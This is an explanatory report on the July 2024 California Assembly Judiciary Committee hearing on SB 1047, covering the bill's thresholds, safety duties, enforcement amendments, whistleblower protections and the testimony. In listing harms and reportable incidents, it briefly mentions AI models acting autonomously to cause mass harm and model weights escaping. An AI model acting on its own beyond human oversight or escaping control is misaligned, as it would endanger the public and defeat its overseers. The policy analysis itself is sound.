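# The July 2024 Assembly Judiciary Committee hearing on California's SB 1047

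## What SB 1047 required when it reached the committee

On 2 July 2024, the Judiciary Committee of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's legislature, heard Senate Bill 1047. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, dealt with safety testing for the most expensive AI models. The committee sent it, with amendments, to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

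SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, put duties on the companies that train the largest models, set up a state office to receive their paperwork, and charged the Attorney General with enforcement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had rewritten much of the bill two weeks before Judiciary took it up. Its committee analysis (2024) contains most of the new text and the staff's reasons for each change.

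### Which models and which harms

Nearly every duty in the bill depended on the definition of "covered model". A model qualified if a developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations (the calculations a computer performs during training) at a computing cost above $100 million. A model also qualified if someone made it by fine-tuning an existing covered model, which means training it further on new data, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, and the $100 million threshold would rise with inflation from 2026.

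In June 2024 the staff estimated that the 10^26 threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. As far as anyone outside the companies knew, then, the bill didn't apply to any model yet built. The European Union's AI Act, which the staff cited for comparison, has a threshold of 10^25, a tenth as high.

Because a model had to exceed both the operations threshold and the dollar threshold, cheaper computing would let developers train larger models before the bill applied. Training with 10^26 operations costs $100 million when a dollar buys 10^18 of them. If computing gets cheaper than that, the dollar test sets the limit: at half the price, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. Before the amendments of 5 June, there was no dollar test, and a model could also qualify by performing about as well as a model trained with 10^26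 operations in 2024. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, singled out this change as the one that "severely weakens" the bill. The Privacy Committee's staff saw the problem too. Their amendments let the Frontier Model Division, a new state office, reset the operation counts by regulation from 2027, but only the Legislature could change the $100 million threshold, so California would need another statute if cheaper models turned out to be dangerous.

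Under the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 or more operations created a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became its developer. With fewer operations, the altered model was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's duties extended to it. Unmodified copies also counted as derivatives, as did copies combined with other software.

The staff doubted that an original developer could vouch for a model after other people had altered it that much. Leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), while OpenAI's own guidance said behavior began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The ratio is 65 million to one, yet the bill's line was nearly a third of a threshold-sized training run. The leaked figure may be wrong, as the staff acknowledged, but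 even a thousandfold error would leave an enormous mismatch. They proposed letting the Division change the bill's line as well once better evidence came in.

The harms that the bill aimed to prevent, "critical harms", were these:

1. The creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
2. Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether in one incident or several related ones.
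3. Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from a model that acts autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it with the requisite state of mind.
4. Other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm that came from information a model supplied if the public could get that information anyway. An earlier version had a broader exception, for any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The staff objected that under this exception, the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its maker could just as easily have used a knife. They admitted that their narrower replacement was also imperfect, partly because the "public" information might have originally come from another advanced AI.

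The text that the Legislature published on 3 July, the day after the Judiciary hearing, addressed that last problem by requiring a public source other than a covered model. It also tightened the definitions of two listed harms. A cyberattack now counted only if a model had provided precise instructions for it, and a test of whether the model acted with limited human oversight replaced the phrase about autonomous conduct.

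### What a developer had to do

Before training a covered model, a company had to protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by well-resourced attackers. By then it also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under the company's control.

Limiting the shutdown requirement to what the company controlled mattered to open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and change. Many of them had read earlier drafts as requiring a kill switch in copies they no longer controlled. Under the June wording, developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model, and they did not have to be able to shut down copies on other people's machines.

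The largest task before training was writing a "safety and security protocol", a plan of tests and safeguards. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model, or a derivative, posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The bill's only definition of that standard was that it did not mean full certainty or practical certainty. The protocol had to specify the tests and the results that would count as sufficient, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. It had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications, since a model that is harmless on release may become harmful if someone removes its safeguards. It also had to describe the conditions under which the company would shut the model down.

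Senior staff had to take responsibility for compliance. The company had to give the Frontier Model Division a copy of the protocol, review the protocol every year, and send the Division any revision within ten business days.

After training the model and before using it or offering it to others, the company had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The company also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions and any resulting critical harm back to the model.

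The bill also prohibited developers from using a covered model commercially or publicly, or making it or a derivative available, if an unreasonable risk remained that it could cause or enable a critical harm. The previous draft had said "refrain" instead. The staff found a Merriam-Webster definition of that verb about resisting a passing impulse, and concluded that the earlier wording arguably required developers only to try their best.

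Within 30 days of first releasing a model, the company had to file a certification of compliance, under penalty of perjury, with the Division. It had to file another every year for as long as the model, or any derivative the company controlled, remained in use or available. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certification, which had to state which critical harms the model might reasonably cause, how the signer had verified compliance, and how likely the protocol was to be insufficient even if everyone followed it.

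The company also had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The clock started when it learned of the incident or of facts that made one reasonable to believe in. The bill counted four kinds of event, provided that they demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- the theft, leak or escape of its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts;
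- a critical failure of the technical or administrative controls around it;
- unauthorized use of the model to cause or enable a critical harm.

The June text required developers, from 1 January 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division before using or releasing a covered model. The 3 July version replaced this with a yearly independent audit and a signed report on any failures to comply, so a release no longer had to wait for an auditor's certificate.

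Apart from that certificate, the company needed no outside approval. It wrote its own protocol, judged its own model and certified its own compliance, and the state could challenge it afterwards. Wiener stressed at both Assembly hearings that the bill created no license. The main dispute at the Judiciary hearing was over how heavy the duties were in practice and how much a developer was in effect promising.

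The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the resources involved. The definition covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Cluster operators and developers selling access to covered models also had to publish their prices. The bill provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to give researchers and startups access to machines they could not otherwise afford.

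### From February to 18 June

Wiener published a detailed outline of the proposal in September 2023, in a bill that only stated an intention to legislate, and introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means promoting it alongside its author. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organization. The Senate amended the bill five times and passed it 32 to 1, on 21 May according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

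The Privacy Committee's biggest cut was the "limited duty exemption". Under the 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer could determine before training that its planned model would be no more capable than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another model that already had the exemption. The developer certified this to the Division under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most other duties. A developer that got this wrong in good faith could report the error within 30 days of finishing training and stop operating the model until it complied.

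The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, called this a catch-22 because a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified for the exemption, but could not train the model until it knew. The staff agreed that assessing a model before it existed was confusing. However, they argued that the whole bill rested on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so excusing some of them made little sense. They removed the exemption, which was probably not the fix the Chamber wanted. Every developer of a covered model now had to carry out the full set of duties.

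The same amendments closed a loophole that would have let a developer train a model, copy it onto other machines and claim that the copy was exempt from most requirements. Earlier drafts gave derivative models that exemption without saying that someone else had to own them. The committee also placed the Division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community.

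Two large parts of the bill were still unfinished. In the analysis, Wiener committed to working with the Judiciary Committee to restructure the enforcement provisions and expand the whistleblower protections. He also promised, among other things, to place CalCompute within California's university system and to keep working on the exception for public information. On those terms, the Privacy Committee passed the bill on 18 June. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) lists eight ayes, no noes and three Republicans who did not vote: Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson.

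### How the committee worked

Assembly committees divide bills by subject, and a bill that crosses subjects may need approval from more than one. The Privacy Committee handled the technology, while Judiciary was responsible for civil liability, meaning who can sue whom and for what. When a Chamber of Commerce lobbyist raised liability on 18 June, the Privacy Committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that her committee was deferring to Judiciary "for jurisdictional purposes", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). She added that she sat on both committees and would be having the conversation twice. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) lists twelve members, four of whom also sat on the Privacy Committee: Bauer-Kahan, Isaac Bryan, Dixon and Patterson.

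Most of the bargaining over a bill happens before the hearing. Committee staff negotiate amendments with the author's office and set them out in the analysis, and the author accepts them at the hearing. On 18 June Wiener began to list the changes aloud but stopped after two. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a machine-made transcript, records him accepting "the amendments outlined in the analysis" in a single sentence on 2 July. The spoken hearing therefore left out most of what the committee did to the bill.

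The committee's chair, Ash Kalra, allowed each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each. Everyone else could state only their name, organization and position at the microphone. Members' questions had no time limit, and much of the debate took place during them.

The motion before the committee was "do pass as amended to Appropriations". "Do pass" is a recommendation that the full Assembly pass the bill, and "as amended" means with the accepted changes. Appropriations came next because that committee reviews what bills would cost the state, and SB 1047 called for a new state office.

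A motion of this kind needs ayes from a majority of all the committee's members, seven of the twelve on Judiciary, so being absent or not voting has the same effect as voting no. This is why chairs place bills "on call", holding the vote open after the roll call so that absent members can vote later in the hearing. On 2 July, Kalra had started without a quorum, and members were moving between committees all morning. He placed SB 1047 on call as soon as the secretary had read the roll, and moved on to the next bill without announcing a result.

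## How the committee's amendments changed enforcement

The Judiciary Committee rewrote the two sections of SB 1047 that dealt with lawsuits and whistleblowers. Its amendments added a second state enforcer and some new remedies but did not change the size of the fines. They also protected employees who reported a dangerous model, even if the company had broken no law.

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) dates the committee's analysis to 1 July, the day before the hearing. The amended bill followed on 3 July. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the successive versions, so readers can compare the 3 July text with the 20 June text that the committee started from.

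The reasons for these changes are hard to trace. The bill texts don't give them, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), only records Wiener's promise to rework these sections with the Judiciary Committee. California Insider reported that the Judiciary staff saw "unprecedented opportunities and significant challenges" in AI and worried that highly trained models can behave unpredictably. That worry is a reason to regulate such models, but it doesn't explain any particular amendment.

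| | 20 June text | 3 July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Attorney General | Attorney General, plus the Labor Commissioner for some whistleblower violations |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | Same |
| Injunction or deletion of the model | Only after harm or under an imminent threat | Same, but also reaching derivatives the developer controls |
| Full shutdown order | No harm needed for violations from 2026 | Only after harm or under an imminent threat |
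| Damages | For people harmed, for violations from July 2025 | No delay, and no mention of who receives them |
| State's legal costs | No provision | Recoverable |
| Reports protected | Breaches of the safety duties | Also unreasonable risks of critical harm, even if lawful |
| Where employees could report | Attorney General | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner |

### Who could sue, and over what

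Under the June text, the Attorney General could bring a civil action on finding that someone was violating the Act. The July text dropped that precondition and listed three kinds of unlawful act:

- a developer's breach of the safety duties or of the duty to publish prices;
- a computing cluster operator's breach of its duties to identify customers and publish prices;
- a developer's breach of the whistleblower rules.

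The June wording had already covered everything on the list, because it applied to any violation of the Act. The list mostly made the law easier to read, but it also created a small mismatch. The July whistleblower rules bound a developer's contractors and subcontractors as well, while the list made only the developer's own breach unlawful. Another clause let the Attorney General enforce "any provision" of the Act, so a court might have allowed enforcement against contractors anyway, though a contractor's lawyer would surely have pointed out the mismatch.

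The amendments gave the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles wage claims and workplace retaliation, the power to enforce part of the bill. The Commissioner could sue only over violations of the whistleblower rules that would also violate the Labor Code.

Neither version contained a private right of action, so individuals and companies could not sue under the Act, even if a covered model had injured them. The one exception was that employees could ask a court for temporary protection against retaliation. Both versions left people's rights under other laws intact.

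The amendments also gave judges less choice over remedies. Under the June version, a court "may award any" of the listed remedies. The July version made the state "entitled to recover all of the following". A judge could still set a low civil penalty, since the bill specified only a maximum, but the new wording made it harder to refuse a remedy outright once the state had proved its case and met that remedy's conditions.

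### When a court could step in

The June and July versions both restricted injunctive relief, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Under the July version, a court could grant it only if a covered model had caused death or bodily harm, had harmed property or led to its theft or misappropriation, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The June condition was nearly the same.

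This condition was much easier to meet than the bill's definition of critical harm because it set no minimum for property damage. A covered model that destroyed one customer's database would arguably have met it.

Before any harm occurred, though, the state had limited power to enforce the bill. If a company released a covered model in 2026 without writing a safety and security protocol, and nothing had gone wrong yet, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. But a court could not order the company to write the protocol or withdraw the model unless there was an imminent threat. The committee kept this arrangement, which is odd for a law meant to prevent disasters.

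The July text was narrower on one point. In June, the harm requirement applied to injunctions and to orders to delete a model and its weights, but full shutdown orders were in a separate paragraph on "other relief" that had no such requirement. Read literally, the June text let a court shut down a model that had harmed nobody, as long as the violation occurred in 2026 or later. For earlier violations, the model had to present an imminent threat.

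The committee moved shutdown orders into the injunction paragraph, so the harm requirement applied to them too. The committee may have seen this as a correction, since the Privacy Committee's staff had summarized the earlier scheme as already requiring harm or an imminent threat for shutdown orders and damages, which isn't what the text provided.

The July version still let a court grant "any other relief" it found appropriate. The Attorney General could have argued that this clause allowed orders before any harm occurred, but that reading would have made the harm requirement pointless.

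In exchange, the amendments let a judge order a developer to modify a model, where the June text had named only deletion and shutdown. Orders could also cover every derivative the developer controlled. Without that addition, a company might have deleted the original and kept running a copy. The committee also added declaratory relief, in which a court states what the law requires of the parties, but made it subject to the same harm condition.

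The amendments also changed when enforcement could begin. Under the June text, courts could not order deletion or impose penalties for violations before 1 January 2026, or award damages for violations before 1 July 2025. The July text kept only the delay for penalties. California statutes ordinarily take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a developer that broke the law in early 2025 could have faced damages, and a deletion order if its model had done harm, but no penalties. The change would have mattered only if someone had trained a covered model that soon. Neither the bill texts nor the June analysis gives a reason for removing the other delays.

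### What a violation could cost

The amendments of 5 June based the maximum civil penalty on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, priced at average cloud rates at the time of training. The version the Senate passed had used development cost. The June analysis still described that earlier basis, putting the maximum at 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for any later one. The formulas in the texts of 20 June and 3 July are identical, so the change in the cost base came before the Judiciary hearing.

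For a model whose training compute would cost $100 million at cloud prices, roughly the smallest the bill covered, the maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one under both the 20 June and 3 July texts.

Suppose the company also spent $40 million on data, software and other non-labor costs, and $60 million on salaries. The Senate's formula excludes salaries but includes the other costs, so the base is $140 million, and the maximum penalties are $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one. The 5 June change lowered those maximums by $4 million and $12 million.

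The newer formula could also produce higher maximum penalties for some companies. A developer that owns its chips might spend $60 million on a training run that would cost a cloud customer $100 million. With $20 million in other non-labor costs, its development cost is $80 million, and the Senate's formula gives $8 million and $24 million. The newer formula uses the $100 million cloud price instead of the developer's own costs, so it gives $10 million and $30 million.

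The June analysis doesn't explain the switch from development cost to the cloud price of training compute. One likely reason is that developers already had to calculate almost the same figure to find out whether a model exceeded the $100 million threshold. Using development cost would have left room for arguments over whether to count failed experiments, shared equipment and research for other models.

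The formula left several questions open, including how to count violations. A developer might skip the protocol, fail to report a safety incident and file no certification. If a court counted these as one first violation and two later ones, the maximum penalty for the $100 million model would be $70 million: $10 million for the first and $30 million for each of the others. If it counted them as a single failure to comply, the maximum would be $10 million. The bill had no rule for deciding between the two.

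Fine-tuned models posed a similar problem. Fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations to create a new covered model, which would cost $30 million at a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be $3 million if only the fine-tuning counted as training the new model, or $13 million if the original training counted too.

The maximum penalty also depended on the model, not on how serious the violation was. Failing to publish a price list carried the same maximum as failing to test for bioweapons risk, so judges would have had to distinguish between them. The formula was especially awkward for cluster operators. An operator that failed to identify a customer could presumably face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the customer's model, but if the customer never trained one, there was no cost from which to calculate the maximum.

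The California Chamber of Commerce had told the Privacy Committee that the potential penalties helped make the AI business "too risky in California". The Judiciary Committee made no concession to the Chamber on the penalty formula.

As well as penalties, the June text allowed a court to award damages, including punitive damages, "to persons aggrieved". The July text removed that phrase and entitled the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner to recover damages. It didn't specify whether they had to pass the money on to the people harmed, and neither the text nor the June analysis explains the omission.

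The committee tied punitive damages to California's general punitive damages statute, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. It also let the state recover its attorneys' fees and costs, which helps a public office suing some of the richest companies in the world.

Both versions of the bill would have given the Frontier Model Division some influence over how judges explained the law to juries. They required the Division to propose model jury instructions to the Judicial Council, which sets rules for California's courts and could reject them. The June text required the Division to consider five factors, including whether the developer had followed its own protocol and whether following it fully might plausibly have avoided the harm.

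The July text replaced these with four factors that the proposed instructions had to incorporate: everything the Act required the developer to do, the Division's regulations, the quality of the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how well the developer investigated and managed risks. The first factor still covered whether the developer had followed its own protocol, since the Act required developers to implement their protocols as written. The list no longer included whether following the protocol would have prevented the harm.

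### Contracts and shell companies

The July text voided any contract provision that waived or obstructed liability under the Act, or that shifted it to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. For example, a developer could not use its terms of service to make business customers reimburse it for damages that the state won. The June text had no comparable ban.

A developer could also try to avoid paying by putting the model in a subsidiary with few assets. Under certain conditions, both versions of the bill required courts to disregard the formal separation between related companies and hold them jointly and severally liable, so that the state could collect the full amount from any of them.

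In the June version, the bill's rule on corporate structure applied if someone had purposely and unreasonably designed the structure to limit or avoid liability, and if the structure obstructed the collection of penalties or the enforcement of an injunction. The July version also required the state to show that the design had caused the obstruction. This gave a better defense to a company whose structure obstructed enforcement for innocent reasons. The committee added that courts should apply the rule "to the maximum extent allowed by law", which encouraged them to use it but left it subject to any limits in other law.

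### Whistleblowers

The June text protected employees who told the Attorney General that their company was not complying with the bill's safety duties, if they had reasonable cause to believe it. A developer could not prevent such a disclosure or retaliate for it. This followed California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

The July text also protected employees who reported that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, even if the model wasn't a covered model and the employer was complying with every law. For example, an engineer might believe that a model trained with half the threshold amount of computing power could help someone build a biological weapon. The July text would protect the engineer for reporting that danger, whereas under the June text the engineer had no protection under the Act and the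 developer had no safety duties for that model.

However, the rule applied only to developers of covered models and their contractors and subcontractors. It would not have protected an engineer at a company that made only smaller models, however dangerous those models were. The protection also would not have started until someone trained a model large enough for the bill to cover.

The demand for wider protection may have come from the concerns in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the June 2024 open letter with which the Privacy Committee's analysis opened. In it, current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and they criticized the companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. Protecting reports about lawful but dangerous models fits that complaint well, though the analysis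 doesn't mention this change.

The July text also barred developers from using confidentiality agreements or other terms of employment to stop people from reporting. Employees could now report to the Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General. If it served the public interest, either official could publish a complaint or a summary of it, or pass it to the Governor or the Frontier Model Division. The Act didn't protect disclosures that employees made directly to the Division or to journalists.

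Both versions defined "employee" to include corporate officers and some outsiders. The June version counted contractors and unpaid advisors if they worked on assessing, managing or addressing a model's "hazardous capabilities". The July version added subcontractors, and its punctuation suggests that only unpaid advisors still had to do that work. It also kept the phrase "hazardous capabilities", which the Privacy Committee had replaced with "critical harm" in the bill's definitions two weeks earlier.

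The developer's duties toward its staff became more specific. In June, it had to give everyone working on covered models clear notice of their rights. The July text extended this to contractors and subcontractors and offered a developer two ways to show that it had complied:

1. Keep a notice posted in every workplace and give equivalent notice to new hires and, periodically, to remote workers.
2. Send written notice at least every six months and make sure that every employee acknowledged it.

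Both versions also required an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the person who made the report. The June channel covered breaches of the safety duties and misleading statements about the protocol. The July text added violations of any other law and failures to tell employees about known risks. Companies now had to keep the records for seven years. The July text also kept, in more precise terms, a requirement that companies share each report and the response at least quarterly with officers and directors whom the report didn't implicate.

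The July text went further and directly prohibited misleading statements about the protocol, but only where they already violated competition law or another state law. In practice, this added the Act's penalties to those of the other law. The committee also gave the Division's employees a way to report wrongdoing within the Division through the State Auditor.

An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for temporary or preliminary injunctive relief, such as an order restoring the job while the case continued. The June text only cited the Labor Code sections that provide this remedy, while the July text stated it directly. Unlike the state, the employee didn't have to show that a model had harmed anyone. The Act gave employees no right to damages but preserved their claims under existing whistleblower law.

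The broadest new protection was probably also the hardest to enforce. The Labor Commissioner could sue only over conduct that also violated the Labor Code, and that code's general whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law, but not those who report lawful dangers. If a company fired an engineer for reporting a dangerous model that broke no law, the Commissioner might have been unable to sue, and the engineer would have depended on the Attorney General to seek a penalty.

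## The testimony, the members' questions and the vote

Much of the hearing was an argument about what the bill required. The Chamber of Commerce's witness said developers would have to guarantee they could prevent certain harms, and Wiener answered that this was "simply untrue". He was right, but some of his own statements about lawsuits don't match the bill's text either.

Wiener's two main witnesses came from groups sponsoring the bill. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, directed the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and had helped create widely used tests of AI models, including one related to weapons of mass destruction. Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at the youth organization Encode Justice, told the committee that people at the organization had faced threats over the bill.

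Laura Bennett spoke against SB 1047 on behalf of the California Chamber of Commerce. The other opposing witness was Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of Databricks and three other companies. Three of the four build on open-source software from Berkeley, so he had a business interest in open source as well as an academic one.

Wiener also brought Chris Painter to answer technical questions about safety testing. Painter was policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. The two sides disagreed about whether adequate tests existed, but according to CalMatters' transcript, nobody asked Painter any technical questions.

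### Who took a position

Supporters who spoke at the microphone included Consumer Watchdog, the labor union SEIU California, TechEquity and a startup called Momentum. Most of the opponents were business groups, such as TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Bay Area Council. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent a representative to oppose the bill, as did Context Fund, which spoke for open-source developers. No frontier AI developer spoke in its own name.

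Some companies had taken positions in writing. The Judiciary Committee's analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, lists Google as "oppose unless amended" and Meta under "concerns". IBM opposed the bill outright. The analysis also summarizes objections from Microsoft, though it doesn't list Microsoft as an opponent. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear among the registered positions.

The list has nearly 50 organizations in support and about 170 in opposition. In the spring, a Senate committee's analysis had listed only nine opponents, all business associations. Most of the new opponents were startups, and the startup investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill. Few of the startups could have spent $100 million on training a model, so the bill would have given them few or no duties. Bennett argued on their behalf that they would lose the chance to build on the newest models if developers held those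 models back.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Oakland Privacy and the American Economic Liberties Project would support the bill only with changes. Unlike the Chamber, which complained that the bill created too much liability, all three thought it created too little and wanted a private right of action.

### Guarantees and perjury

Bennett said the bill would make developers certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model "will not lead to certain outcomes", whatever third parties did with it. The bill instead required an executive to swear that the company had complied with its duties, not that the model was harmless, and to describe the critical harms the model might cause.

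The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance, not certainty. Wiener described the duty as evaluating the model for huge risks and taking basic steps to reduce them, "not eliminate" them. That was a fair description, but it left out the ban on releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. The ban could have stopped a release even after a company had done the tests and taken the steps.

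Bennett's argument about third parties was stronger. The protocol had to cover copies that other people might modify, so an executive who certified compliance was also vouching for the company's judgment about what those people might change. The Privacy Committee's staff had also doubted that a developer could do this, which they called "guaranteeing the safety" of such copies. That phrase overstated the legal standard, but complying would still have been difficult in practice.

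On perjury, Wiener said that the bill would not send any AI developers to prison, and he called the claim that it would a scare tactic. He compared the certificate to a driver's license application or a tax return, where an intentional lie is perjury but a mistake isn't. That comparison addresses the fear that a developer could go to prison because a model did something unexpected. But an executive who knowingly lied could still be prosecuted, so Wiener's assurance that no developers would go to prison was too broad.

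Tax returns mostly concern facts the signer can look up, while a certificate under SB 1047 would have included judgments about what a new kind of software might do. Experts could disagree about those judgments. An honest mistake still wouldn't have been perjury, but a cautious lawyer might have advised an executive to attach many caveats.

Bennett compared the bill to a law that would make engine designers certify that nobody could use their engines to build an unreasonably dangerous car, and then hold them "automatically liable" for the result. Wiener accepted the comparison and used it to defend the bill. He said governments punish people who misuse cars and planes but also require manufacturers to design those machines safely.

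The bill made failures to comply unlawful, not harm by itself, so it did not impose the automatic, or strict, liability that Bennett described. An amendment that Wiener accepted that morning also addressed her point about components. It excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause that harm. Bennett said the Chamber was still studying the amendments but expected its objections to remain.

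The exclusion left some uncertainty. After a disaster, a court might have had to decide whether the risk had been unreasonable when the company released the model. Judges and juries would know that the disaster had happened, which can make the earlier risk look much less reasonable. Developers already face this problem in ordinary negligence cases, but the bill would have added a state penalty.

### Who could sue, and for what

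Wiener told the committee several times that only the Attorney General could sue. The amendments he had just accepted also let the Labor Commissioner sue over some whistleblower violations, but this small exception didn't affect his main point that members of the public could not sue under the bill.

Wiener made a more serious error when he answered Joe Patterson, a Republican member who worried that the penalties were too heavy. Wiener said that the state could sue only if a developer had failed to do what the bill required and catastrophic harm had followed. The second condition was not in the bill. Civil penalties required no harm, and even an order to shut down a model didn't require a catastrophe.

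In his opening statement, Wiener had described the rule more accurately, saying a company would be liable if it skipped the safety evaluation or violated another provision. The later description made the bill sound much weaker than it was, because it implied that a company could ignore every duty without facing a lawsuit until its model caused a catastrophe.

He also argued that lawsuits would be rare because the Attorney General lacked the capacity to "run around suing everyone" and would choose only extreme cases. As an example, he cited housing law, where the office had filed very few suits. That argument may have reassured Patterson, but it resembled the American Economic Liberties Project's complaint that scarce budgets would limit enforcement.

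Wiener argued more broadly that developers already faced more liability than the bill would create, because anyone harmed by an AI model of any size could sue its developer under tort law. The Judiciary Committee's staff cautiously agreed, writing that existing law seemed "flexible enough" for injured people to recover damages, and that "at least in theory" it should allow a claim against a developer who had acted negligently, recklessly or intentionally.

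Under existing law, a person injured by someone else's misuse of a model could sue the developer, but to win they would have to show that the developer had owed them a duty of care, had breached it and had caused the injury. Wiener acknowledged that developers could contest such claims and that the law was still developing. Developers were therefore exposed to a broad range of claims, but nobody knew how many would succeed in court.

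The comparison was also incomplete because the bill preserved people's rights under other laws, including tort law, so a developer would have faced both the old liability and the new. Patterson asked why the bill added enforcement by the Attorney General if people could already sue. Wiener replied that the bill defined a specific responsibility, safety testing, which he hoped would prevent the injuries that lead to lawsuits.

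That specific responsibility could have helped private plaintiffs too. California courts can presume that someone who broke a statute was negligent if the violation harmed a person the statute was meant to protect, in a way it was meant to prevent. The injured person sues for negligence, not under the statute, so the lack of a private right of action doesn't necessarily rule this out.

Suppose a covered model gave someone precise instructions for a cyberattack that did $600 million of damage to a power grid, and its developer had never tested it for that risk. Without SB 1047, the victims would have to persuade a court that a careful developer would have run the tests. The bill would let them point to a legal duty to test and argue that the developer should have to justify not testing, though they would still have to prove that testing would have made a difference.

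The presumption would have been harder to use for smaller injuries, because the bill targeted critical harms. But a developer's protocol, certificates and audit reports could have become evidence in other cases, perhaps by showing that the developer knew of a danger. They could also have helped a careful developer defend itself. None of this came up at the hearing, where Wiener presented liability under the bill as narrow and separate from private lawsuits.

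### Open-source models

Kalra asked what liability developers would face once a model was open source. Wiener said they would not have to be able to shut down copies that had left their possession. He added that if someone fine-tuned a model past a certain threshold, the original developer was "no longer responsible" because the result was effectively a new model.

He described the shutdown rule accurately. The fine-tuning rule protected original developers less than his answer suggested. Someone might remove a model's safeguards for a tiny fraction of the cost of reaching the threshold, and in that likely case the original developer's duties still covered the altered copy.

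Even above the threshold, the original developer still had to explain in its protocol how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model with hazardous capabilities.

These duties burdened open-source developers more than companies that kept their models on their own servers. A company that sells access can watch for misuse and change its safeguards later, but a company that has published a model's weights can't take them back. That is a reason for more caution before release, as the bill's supporters would say, but it also explains why the shutdown amendment did not settle the dispute.

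Stoica predicted that if the bill passed, "within one year we will all use open source models developed overseas", most likely in China. He argued that the law would discourage Californians from building open models when Chinese ones were already competitive. Three of the six best open models were Chinese, according to the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a model-comparison project from Berkeley. He also expected researchers to leave California for places with fewer restrictions, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

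The rankings supported the claim that Chinese developers were close competitors. They couldn't show that a California safety law would make everyone switch within a year, and Stoica gave no other evidence for the timing. The bill also didn't cover smaller open models, so Californians could have kept building them without new duties.

By December 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were Chinese, though American companies still released their own. OpenAI, for example, published two, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Stoica had predicted what would happen if SB 1047 became law, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested and the Chinese lead can't be an effect of it.

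Wiener responded to the fear of an exodus by saying that a company could not avoid the bill by moving to Miami, because it would apply to anyone doing business in California. The bill's definition of a developer had no geographic limit, so he was presumably relying on the general limits of a state's power. His answer didn't address researchers who might move abroad, or foreign developers who published a model but did no business in the state.

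### Voluntary commitments

Wiener and his witnesses stressed that the large AI companies had already promised to do this kind of testing. They cited voluntary commitments that the White House announced in July 2023 and others that companies made at a summit in Seoul about a month before the hearing. Wiener said all the large labs had made such promises, while Gandhi said "almost every major AI lab" had. Gandhi said the bill simply codified what the industry accepted as best practice.

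SB 1047 went further than a promise to test by adding sworn certificates, state penalties and duties concerning copies of a model that other people modified. A company could sincerely support safety testing and still object to those additions. In the spring, a coalition of industry associations had told a Senate committee that an earlier version of the bill was more far-reaching than any voluntary commitment or federal guidance to date, partly because of how it treated fine-tuning.

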